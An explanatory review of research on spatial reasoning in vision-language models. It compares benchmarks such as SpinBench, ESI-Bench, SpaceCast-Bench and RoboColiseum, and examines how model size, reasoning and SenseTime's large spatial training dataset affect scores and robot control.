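Progress is fast, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one index. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built specially for robots. Playground sells such evaluations, so it gains from interest in them. It has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026 the best system could do a quarter of their tasks reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five, and by late November it could do 43%. Playground's headline figure for the same period, a more than ninefold gain in "relative capabilities", sounds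 larger than it is. The index appears to use the odds of beating an older robot policy called π0, which are now about 104 to 1. A ninefold rise to that level means winning 99% of comparisons instead of about 92%.

### Does a spatial score predict a robot score?

Wang and colleagues directly tested the link between spatial reasoning scores and robot control, using four small open models already evaluated on SITE, their multiple-choice benchmark. They fine-tuned each model on 40 to 160 demonstrations per task from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and measured how far the arm's hand ended up from the target object.

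| Model | SITE score | Average final distance | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 18.4 | 0.268 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.5 | 0.139 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 30.2 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4 | 0.030 | 38 |

The correlation between SITE score and closeness to the target is 0.902, where 1 is a perfect straight line, but it rests on only four data points. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to almost 1. Model size is another possible explanation, since the smallest model did worst on both measures. SITE score also tracks task completion poorly, with only 1.2 points separating a model that completed 38% of its tasks from one that completed none. Wang and colleagues call this a "toy experiment", which is a fair description.

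新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* covers RoboColiseum, a larger test with stronger models. This simulated robot benchmark scores spatial understanding separately from general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking goods. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon all beat the specialised robot policies on spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon on manipulation. The different rankings suggest that spatial skill alone is not enough for handling objects.

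### Choosing what to look at

Most spatial tests supply the pictures, so they don't measure whether a model can get its own, as a robot must. *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 3,081 tasks set in simulated homes and other buildings. In one, the model must say whether an object is inside a glass or behind it, but the picture from the starting position fits both answers.

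At each step the model sees the current view and picks one action, such as moving forward, turning left, picking something up or pouring out a container. It can take up to 30 steps before it has to answer. The researchers compared this with giving the model only the starting view, 30 views from a random walk, or the views from a route known to contain enough information to answer the question. The table gives percent accuracy for six of the 29 question types.

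| Question | GPT-5, one view | GPT-5, random views | GPT-5, exploring | GPT-5, ideal views | People, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object inside the glass? | 30.3 | 36.7 | 66.1 | 96.3 | 93.6 |
| Are the teddy bears touching? | 40.0 | 41.7 | 64.2 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| How can all the toys fit into the boxes? | 45.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| How many balls are under the blanket? | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
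| What does the mirror show about where things are? | 50.4 | 38.9 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Do the cups form an equilateral triangle? | 25.3 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 74.3 |

On the first three questions, GPT-5 does well when given the right views but often fails to find them itself. On the mirror and triangle questions, even ideal views hardly help, so the weakness there is in interpreting the images. Scores with ideal views slightly overstate the model's ability, because a sequence that ends with the glass being emptied also reveals which action matters.

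Unlike the robot tests, ESI-Bench has a human baseline under the same controls. Its 28 participants, who had never seen such tasks, chose from the same list of actions as the models, saw the same pictures and had the same 30 steps. Over the whole benchmark, people got 75.3% right, Gemini 3.1 got 56.9% and GPT-5 got 51.6%. A baseline that saw only the questions got 36.6%, so Gemini's lead over it was about half as large as people's.

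With only the starting view, people often did no better than the models, but they did better once they could move. People looked from clearly different viewpoints in 72% of their runs, compared with 44% for Gemini and 39% for GPT-5. They changed their answer after seeing more in 41% of runs, compared with 19% and 16%. In one example, a model that had to tell a cupboard from a piano guessed cupboard, stepped back and to the left, and became more confident in its wrong answer. Allowing more steps doesn't fix this, since Gemini's accuracy stopped rising at about 30 steps.

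Exact positions helped, as they did with the mazes. Gemini scored 68.0% with a scene description taken directly from the simulator. It scored 51.6%, worse than with the pictures alone, when other software had reconstructed the description from the pictures. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which may explore better.

### Telling spatial errors from the rest

A robot can fail to grasp a cup because it misjudges where the cup is, moves too late, holds it badly or carries out a good plan clumsily. Researchers can separate some of these causes by removing one source of error and seeing which failures remain.

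Timing is the easiest factor to remove from these tests. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while models worked out the next command for the legged robots, but direct control still mostly failed. In Hong and colleagues' ESI-Bench, the scene also stays paused until the next action. They deliberately left out grip and motor control by making "pick up" a single command, so the 18-point gap between Gemini and people comes from choosing and interpreting views.

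The clearest evidence that missing spatial information limits models steering a robot arm comes from Berman and colleagues. They gave models a cursor to move over the gripper camera's picture, which reported the object at that point and its distance. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The hand and the commands had not changed, so many of its earlier failures must have come from not knowing exactly where things were. A compass reading likewise improved navigation for every model tested. Coloured depth maps, which contain similar information in a less exact form, made little difference. Even with the cursor, about two in three attempts failed, some presumably because of problems with grip or control.

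When language models steered a real robot dog, their mistakes were spatial. One model saw a small bin, judged it to be safely to the left and steered the robot into it. Another, Grok 4.1 Fast, headed for a table's reflection in a glass door. No model completed a loop of the office corridors, mainly because they misjudged when to turn and whether they had already turned.

RoboColiseum describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it with both hands. The testers also tried withholding feedback on how far each movement had missed its target. Without that feedback, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the model needed 35.6 planning decisions per task instead of 16.7.

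GPT-6 Astra fitted the puzzle piece in only two of 20 attempts, and this failure is harder to diagnose. A puzzle piece has to be in almost exactly the right place, whereas a block can land anywhere in a bowl. Astra may have misjudged the slot's position by a few millimetres, or it may have placed the piece correctly but failed to detect that it was catching on the edge. Repeating the 20 attempts with the slot's exact coordinates given to the model would largely settle which.

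## Larger models and more spatial training data: SpinBench and SenseNova-SI

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often with real robot arms as GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models or the data it trains them on, so it's hard to tell what caused the improvement. Causes are easier to study in open models, because developers release them in several sizes and researchers can train them further on data they choose. Studies of open models have tested whether more parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) and more spatial training examples improve spatial reasoning. Both help, though mainly on some kinds of question.

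### Seven groups of tasks

Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) tested 43 vision-language models in *SpinBench* on 2,739 questions about turned objects and changed viewpoints. They designed the benchmark on the premise that perspective-taking depends on simpler skills. To work out how a crowded table looks from its left side, for example, a viewer has to recognise each object from a new angle, know where the objects are relative to one another, and imagine how a turn changes that arrangement. Six groups of tasks test the simpler skills separately, and a seventh tests perspective-taking itself. The pictures show household products, cars, faces and computer-generated tabletops. All movements are horizontal, so no question depends on height.

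The table shows one task from each group. The scores are Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. Like chance-adjusted accuracy, kappa corrects for guessing.

| Group | Example task | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matching | Find the one picture of four that shows a different object | 92 | 98 |
| Object relations | Say which of two objects is on the left | 95 | 91 |
| Movement | Say whether an object moved left or right between two pictures | 92 | 92 |
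| Rotation | Say whether a household object turned clockwise or anticlockwise | 12 | 93 |
| Standard views | Pick the picture that shows a household object from the left or right | 67 | 95 |
| Mental rotation | Pick the picture that shows a tabletop object after a given turn | 23 | 92 |
| Perspective-taking | Pick the picture that shows the tabletop from another side | 22 | 86 |

People answered 91.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5, the best model, answered 78.5%. Many questions have only two options, which raises the raw percentages, and even the weakest model got 45.2%. GPT-5 matches people on relations within a picture and on sideways movement, but it trails them by more than 60 points on three other tasks in the table.

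People also find some of these tasks harder than others. Across the 51 question types, models tended to be less accurate on those that took people longer (a correlation of −0.54). The difficulty is therefore partly in the tasks themselves, although people still mostly answer correctly.

Some of the perspective questions can be answered without looking at the picture. They give a verbal hint, for example that the clamp is in front of the marker, and ask which of the two would appear closer from the back. The order reverses from the back, so the answer is the marker. Zhang and colleagues report that 16 of 39 models did worse than guessing on these questions, while seven got more than 95% right. GPT-5 made no mistakes on them. When the new viewpoint was at the left or right, so that "closer" becomes "further left" or "further right", GPT-5 scored 53 with the verbal hint and 38 without it. People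 scored 89 with or without the hint.

### Whose left?

One set of SpinBench questions shows a person's face before and after a turn and asks which way the person turned. A turn to the person's own left is a turn to the right for someone facing them. The set includes questions from both viewpoints, and each question specifies which one to use.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of these questions right when they were asked from the viewer's perspective and 17% when they were asked from the person's own. Molmo-7B, a small open model that ranks near the bottom overall, got the same scores. Guessing would produce about 50% on each version, so both models evidently detected which way the person turned but answered from the viewer's perspective regardless of the question. Zhang and colleagues suspect this bias comes from training data full of first-person descriptions. The bias would matter for a care robot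 told to stand on a patient's left.

GPT-5 shows little bias toward the viewer's perspective. It got 81% right from the viewer's perspective and 78% from the person's, while GPT-4.1 got 64% and 34%. Humans got 62% and 81%, so they also confuse the two perspectives, but they do better from the person's.

Zhang and colleagues describe a general bias towards the viewer's perspective, but their results don't all show it. On a related task, where the model picks the picture that shows a face from the left or the right, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right when "left" and "right" meant the person's own left and right, but only 14% when they meant the viewer's. The model seems to use one meaning of "left" for each type of question, and not always the viewer's.

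### Skills that grow with size and skills that don't

The open model family InternVL3 comes in several sizes with broadly the same training recipe, so comparing them shows the effect of adding parameters. The table gives the same kind of score for models with 1 to 38 billion parameters.

| Task | 1 billion | 2 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 38 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front or behind, one picture | 31 | 63 | 68 | 91 | 93 | 100 |
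| Different object among four pictures | −10 | 23 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Moved left or right | 0 | 0 | 49 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| Mental rotation of a tabletop object | −6 | 2 | −4 | 9 | 29 | 92 |
| Turned clockwise or anticlockwise | −13 | −18 | −15 | 6 | −1 | 93 |
| Tabletop from another side | 6 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −4 | 86 |

As models get larger, they steadily improve at judging spatial relations within one picture. Their ability to recognise an object from different angles jumps from poor to nearly perfect between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and their accuracy on sideways movement rises at a slightly larger size. Accuracy stays at chance for identifying the direction of a turn or the view from another side, even in a model 38 times larger than the smallest.

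Zhang and colleagues interpret the jump as an ability that emerges once a model has enough capacity. But the threshold also depends on training. The two-billion-parameter models of three successive generations (InternVL2.5, 3 and 3.5) scored 6, 23 and 74 on the same recognition task. In the oldest generation, the score also rose gradually with size, from −7 at one billion parameters to 6, 38 and 60 at two, four and eight billion. The change in InternVL3 may look sudden partly because there is no model between two and eight billion parameters.

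Images with about ten times as many pixels made no systematic difference to accuracy, and placing a depth map beside the photograph lowered the accuracy of nearly every model tested with one. Coloured depth maps also did little for the robot-controlling models in Berman and colleagues' tests. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) follows up on SpinBench's finding about rotation by testing models on turns of different sizes and examining how precisely their internal activations encode the angle. It also proposes RotationCue, a method that improves the models' reasoning about rotation without changing the pictures.

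### Separating size from newer training and longer reasoning

Cai and colleagues also included model families in several sizes in their comparison of eight benchmarks. The models' average scores are adjusted for chance, and people average 86.4 on the same scale.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.8 (3 billion) | 15.0 (7 billion) | 22.4 (72 billion) |
| InternVL3 | 20.1 (8 billion) | not tested | 26.1 (78 billion) |
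| GPT-5 | 24.6 (nano) | 38.0 (mini) | 43.1 (full model) |

Making Qwen2.5-VL 24 times larger raised its overall score by fewer than ten points. Almost half of the gain came from CoreCognition, which mostly doesn't test spatial reasoning, and SITE, where people score relatively low. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and on MindCube, the largest model scored at most about a point higher than the smallest. InternVL3 gained six points from a tenfold increase in size but lost two on MindCube. Scores differ more between GPT-5's versions, but OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes and may also have trained them differently.

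A newer training recipe can raise scores more than extra parameters do. *SpatialTree* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a benchmark of 27 spatial abilities. Qwen2.5-VL scored 33.0 with 72 billion parameters, while its successor Qwen3-VL scored 35.3 with 30 billion. On SpinBench, the newer model scored 67.4% with 8 billion parameters and the older one 65.4% with 32 billion. Newer models don't always score higher, though. InternVL3.5 with 38 billion parameters scored 70.3% on SpinBench, two points below the InternVL3 model of the same size.

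A new model generation may improve substantially on only one benchmark. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, SenseTime's paper on its SenseNova-SI models, lists VSI-Bench scores of 32.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 57.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The newer model gained only four points on MMSI-Bench and scored almost seven points lower on MindCube. VSI-Bench's question templates had been public for months before Qwen3-VL came out, so similar questions in its training data could explain much of the jump.

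The effect of longer reasoning is easier to isolate, because developers can switch reasoning off in the same model. On the SpatialTree benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.1 with reasoning and 41.4 without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 39.0 with reasoning and 35.8 without it. Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most at open-ended exploration (63.3 against 46.0) and locating objects (61.6 against 47.0), but did not help it judge orientation or carry out a goal.

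In small models, written reasoning helps less reliably. SenseTime trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 questions about directions. It scored 40.6 on VSI-Bench when it answered directly, and between 17.0 and 31.8 when trained to write out its reasoning first. The team found that long written descriptions of space tend to contain contradictions. But on SpinBench, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1, a similarly sized model specialised for physical reasoning, gained 22 points on average when it wrote out its reasoning, mostly on perspective questions.

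### Eight million spatial examples

SenseTime's main experiment changed the training data and kept the models the same. The team assembled about 8.5 million examples, each pairing a question about one or more pictures with its answer. About 0.6 million are general questions, and about 3.3 million come from existing spatial datasets. Those datasets include Cambrian-S's training questions, which resemble VSI-Bench's, and MindCube's training questions, which don't overlap with its test.

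The existing sets contained many questions about measurements and about relations within one view, but few about other viewpoints or the full shape of an object. SenseTime therefore generated another 4.5 million examples, emphasizing perspective-taking. In some, the model must match an object across two pictures. In others, it must work out how the camera moved between them, or how a scene would look from the position of an object or person in it.

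The new questions come from seven collections of photographs and scans that record where each camera stood or where each object is, so a program can calculate the answers. The program ignores floors, walls, and objects that are too small or mostly hidden. It picks pictures that overlap enough to connect but not so much that the connection is obvious. For scanned rooms, it adds a frame only if earlier frames already show between 3% and 20% of the points in it. Some pictures show several identical objects on a table, so a model can tell them apart only by their positions.

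SenseTime then trained four open models on this data without altering their design. Each run took about three days on 128 graphics processors. The table shows how the scores of InternVL3-8B, the strongest of the four models, changed with the amount of data.

| Examples (millions) | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube | SITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 36.0 | 58.8 | 44.5 |
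| 2 | 60.3 | 39.6 | 76.2 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 64.4 | 41.9 | 81.1 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 62.7 | 41.9 | 83.9 | 45.2 |
| 5 | 65.9 | 40.8 | 81.7 | 46.0 |
| 6 | 66.3 | 41.8 | 85.0 | 47.0 |
| 7 | 67.9 | 42.3 | 85.7 | 46.5 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 43.3 | 85.6 | 47.7 |
| People | 79.2 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 67.5 |

The first million training examples added 14 points on VSI-Bench, 8 on MMSI-Bench and 17 on MindCube. The last five million added about four on VSI-Bench, one on MMSI-Bench and five on MindCube. The SITE score barely changed after the second million. Even if the gains on MMSI-Bench continued at the recent pace, which is slowing, the model would need well over a hundred million more examples to reach the human score.

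Differences of two or three points between rows are probably noise. Adding the fourth million training examples lowered the VSI-Bench score, and in a separate run, training on 800,000 examples gave the same SITE score as the full set, 47.7. On ViewSpatial, a benchmark about viewpoints, the paper reports a score of 52.0 for the model before spatial training in one table and about 38.7 in others, so the gain is either 3 points or 16.

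The trained model has only eight billion parameters, but it beats GPT-5 on VSI-Bench (68.8 against 55.0) and MindCube (85.7 against 56.3), and narrowly on MMSI-Bench (43.3 against 41.8). GPT-5 is far ahead on SITE, with 61.9.

### Checks for shortcuts

Brown and colleagues had already shown that a model's VSI-Bench score can rise considerably without its visual ability improving, so SenseTime ran several checks. In one, it trained the same model on 800,000 examples twice, once with the pictures and once without.

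| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without pictures | Trained with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 50.2 | 60.9 |
| VSI-Bench, cleaned version | 38.5 | 42.4 | 53.8 |
| MindCube | 41.5 | 44.2 | 56.9 |
| SITE | 41.1 | 42.5 | 47.7 |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 28.2 | 36.4 |

Training without pictures produced 43% of the gain on VSI-Bench, a quarter of the gain on the cleaned version, and almost none of the gain on MMSI-Bench. The eight-point gain on MMSI-Bench is smaller than the gains on VSI-Bench and MindCube, but it is more trustworthy because it depended on the pictures.

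On MindCube, the fully trained model scored 85.6 with the pictures and 52.5 without them. Guessing scores 33. Even without the pictures, it beat the 41.5 that the original model scored with them. SenseTime reasonably cites the 33-point drop as proof that the model uses what it sees. But Gemini 3 Pro drops by almost as much, from 70.9 to 39.7. SenseNova-SI leads Gemini by 15 points with the pictures and 13 without them, so regularities in MindCube's questions could account for most of its lead. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a model that can work out the answer from the pictures doesn't need the regularities.

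When SenseTime changed the order of the answer options, the model got 75.6% of the MindCube questions right in every order, compared with 59.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier model trained only on MindCube's questions fell from 51.7% to 23.1% when it had to be right in every order, and it scored 50.7% without any pictures.

SenseTime also tested whether the skills extend beyond the training conditions. The model trained on at most 16 frames per video, but it scored 68.7 on VSI-Bench with 32 frames, 68.8 with 64 and 66.3 with 128. The team also trained a model on a single dataset that matches first-person videos with videos of the same activity filmed from outside. That model improved at finding paths through mazes in SITE and at working out camera positions in MMSI-Bench, two tasks that look quite different from the training questions. The paper describes these results as selected cases and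 early signs.

Training lowered the model's score from 92.1 to 84.9 on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, and from 85.2 to 79.0 on AI2D, a test about science diagrams. The paper describes the losses on general tests as marginal, which understates drops of six or seven points.

### Specialised models on unfamiliar benchmarks

Several other teams have trained models specifically for spatial reasoning, and these models usually do much worse on benchmarks their developers weren't targeting. In SenseTime's tests, Cambrian-S-7B scored 62.9 on VSI-Bench but 27.1 on MMSI-Bench, where guessing scores 25. On BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, it scored 37.9, where guessing scores 38.1, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 55.9. SenseTime was testing its competitors' models, but other researchers have found the same pattern.

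SpinBench tested three small models with spatial training. SpaceQwen2.5-VL-3B scored 48.2%, SpaceOm 48.0% and SpaceThinker 47.4%, all below the 54.0% scored by the general model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. SpaceQwen was made by training that general model further, so its SpinBench score was lower after the additional training than before.

In *SpaceCast-Bench*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a wider selection of models a new test at Zhejiang University in October. The models have to predict what would happen to a room after a change that the pictures don't show. To explain why this matters, they give the example of a robot fetching an envelope from under a book with a cup on it. The robot should foresee that sliding the book will disturb the cup, and move the cup first.

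The benchmark has 3,862 questions about 182 scanned rooms. Some are about the room as pictured, and others are about the room after someone moves or removes one object, or after the whole layout turns while the camera stays still. A program applies each change to the scan and calculates the new directions, distances and lines of sight. In most questions, no single picture shows all the objects involved, so the model has to link them through the pictures in between.

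| Group | Models | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 87.2 |
| Proprietary general models | 9 | 36.0 to 58.0 |
| Open general models | 6 | 30.4 to 39.3 |
| Specialised spatial models | 6 | 25.7 to 29.1 |
| Guessing | | 25.9 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score. It got 69.4% on the turned rooms but only 45.3% on questions about moving or removing a single object. Li and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the 29-point gap between models and people may already be smaller.

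The specialised group includes Cambrian-S and SenseNova-SI-1.2, a slightly later version than the one in SenseTime's paper. SenseNova-SI-1.2 scored highest of the six, at 29.1. Unfamiliar rooms can't explain these scores, because the scans come from ScanNet and ScanNet++, which SenseTime also used for its training data. Three of the six models scored about 25 on the questions with no change, where guessing scores 23.8. Li and colleagues conclude that spatial training doesn't carry over to predicting changes, but these three models had trouble even with the room as it was, which left them little chance of predicting the effects of a change.

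The instruction to reason step by step, which Li and colleagues gave every model, may have hurt these models a little. SenseTime's experiments suggest that it can harm small spatial models, but when Li and colleagues tested two specialised models with and without it, the effect was mixed.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the models a written description of the room's three-dimensional layout. The average score rose by 30.7 points for two proprietary models and by 10.9 for two open general models, but fell by 3.3 for two specialised models. So the stronger general models could often reason about the change once they had the layout, as with the mazes and the robot arm. The specialised models seemed unable to use information in a form they hadn't been trained on.

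Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a small general model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on questions that their program had generated from other rooms. Results on seven benchmarks show how well that training transferred.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceCast-Bench | 34.0 | 65.7 |
| DSI-Bench (moving scenes in video) | 37.3 | 47.4 |
| SPARTQA (spatial questions about text) | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| CLEVRER (collisions in video) | 35.7 | 41.5 |
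| VSI-Bench | 40.7 | 45.3 |
| MMSI-Bench | 27.4 | 28.5 |
| MindCube | 31.2 | 30.8 |

The model gained almost 32 points on the benchmark it trained for, overtaking Gemini 3.5 Flash, and an average of 4.6 points on the six others. Li and colleagues call this transferable improvement, and most of the six scores did rise, but the gain on the benchmark it trained for was about seven times as large. The small model that Cao and colleagues trained to find contradictory views had the same kind of advantage, because it was trained on the type of question it was later tested on.

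SenseTime tested its model on steering a simulated robot arm without any robot training, a task further removed from question answering. With the test's usual instructions, the success rate on spatial tasks rose from 10.4% to 16.6%. With extra hints about which object was which, it rose from 20.8% to 33.3%. The percentages fit a test of 48 attempts, which would make the gains three and six more successes. GPT-4o, a much older general model, scored 37.5% with the usual instructions and 45.8% with the hints.

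### Whether one skill helps another

If spatial skills build on one another, training a basic one should improve the harder ones. Xiao and colleagues tested this. Their benchmark arranges abilities in four levels: perceiving sizes, distances and movement; linking them to language and memory; simulating and planning; and acting, for example by guiding a gripper. Across the models they tested, scores on the upper levels tended to rise and fall together, while scores on the basic perceptual skills were largely independent of each other.

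They then fine-tuned a small model with about 250,000 examples of one basic skill at a time. As a control, they trained a version on general examples only, with the same total amount of text and images.

| Extra training | Overall score | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.0 | |
| Distance | 24.5 | −0.5 |
| Matching points across views | 25.2 | +0.2 |
| Size | 23.5 | −1.5 |
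| Distance, size and matching together | 26.1 | +1.1 |
| The same three plus movement | 27.3 | +2.3 |

Training on distance raised the score for geometry by 3.2 points and the score for carrying out goals, which includes guiding a gripper, by 3.4. It lowered the scores for locating objects and for basic relations by about five points each. Training on matching raised the score for open-ended exploration the most, by 9.4 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that basic skills interfere with one another but support higher ones, and that training several together improves scores by more than the sum of the separate gains.

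The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Most overall scores changed by only one or two points, and the results appear to come from single training runs. The control is also a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, apparently the starting model, scored 27.5 before any of this training, so the best combination only brought it back to its original level. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the score to 30.8. The version that worked best discouraged long reasoning on perceptual questions and encouraged it on planning.

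SenseTime's paper reports larger gains and larger losses. Training on perspective-taking alone raised its model's perspective-taking score by 84% relative to its starting level and its object reconstruction score by 46%. Training on relations within one view raised the score for that skill by 19% but lowered perspective-taking by 19% and reconstruction by 62%. Training on the Cambrian-S questions alone raised the model's VSI-Bench score from 42.1 to 64.0 but lowered its MindCube score from 41.5 to 26.7, which is below chance. Training on one kind of spatial question can thus make a model worse at another, and SenseTime's mixture avoids this mainly by including examples of almost every kind.

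### How much of the gap each route closed

The raw gains are hard to compare because the models started with different gaps to human scores. The table's last column gives each gain as a share of that initial gap. The first two rows use chance-adjusted averages.

| What changed | Test | Before | After | People | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 to 72 billion parameters | Eight benchmarks, average | 12.8 | 22.4 | 86.4 | 13% |
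| InternVL3, 8 to 78 billion parameters | Eight benchmarks, average | 20.1 | 26.1 | 86.4 | 9% |
| SenseTime's data | MindCube | 41.5 | 85.7 | 94.6 | 83% |
| SenseTime's data | VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 68.8 | 79.2 | 72% |
| SenseTime's data | SITE | 41.1 | 47.7 | 67.5 | 25% |
| SenseTime's data | MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 43.3 | 97.2 | 22% |
| SenseTime's data | EmbSpatial | 76.3 | 72.0 | 90.3 | Gap grew by 31% |
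| Li and colleagues' data | SpaceCast-Bench | 34.0 | 65.7 | 87.2 | 60% |
| Li and colleagues' data | MMSI-Bench | 27.4 | 28.5 | 97.2 | 2% |

The three largest shares are all on benchmarks whose question types also appeared in the training data. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions people wrote by hand, SenseTime's model has closed less than a quarter of the gap. Scores on EmbSpatial, which tests relations as a robot or person in the scene would see them, fell for three of the four models SenseTime trained.

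Size also affects what a model can learn from the data. SenseTime trained InternVL3 models with two and eight billion parameters on the same examples. They scored similarly on VSI-Bench, at 63.7 and 68.8, but on MindCube the larger model gained 44 points while the smaller one gained four, reaching 41.8. The team suspects that the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn changes of viewpoint. The eight-billion-parameter models were the largest it trained, so the results don't show whether a model ten times that size would also level off after three million examples. SenseTime doubts that more data alone will bring models to human level, and it released its trained models so that others could look for new methods without repeating the expensive training.
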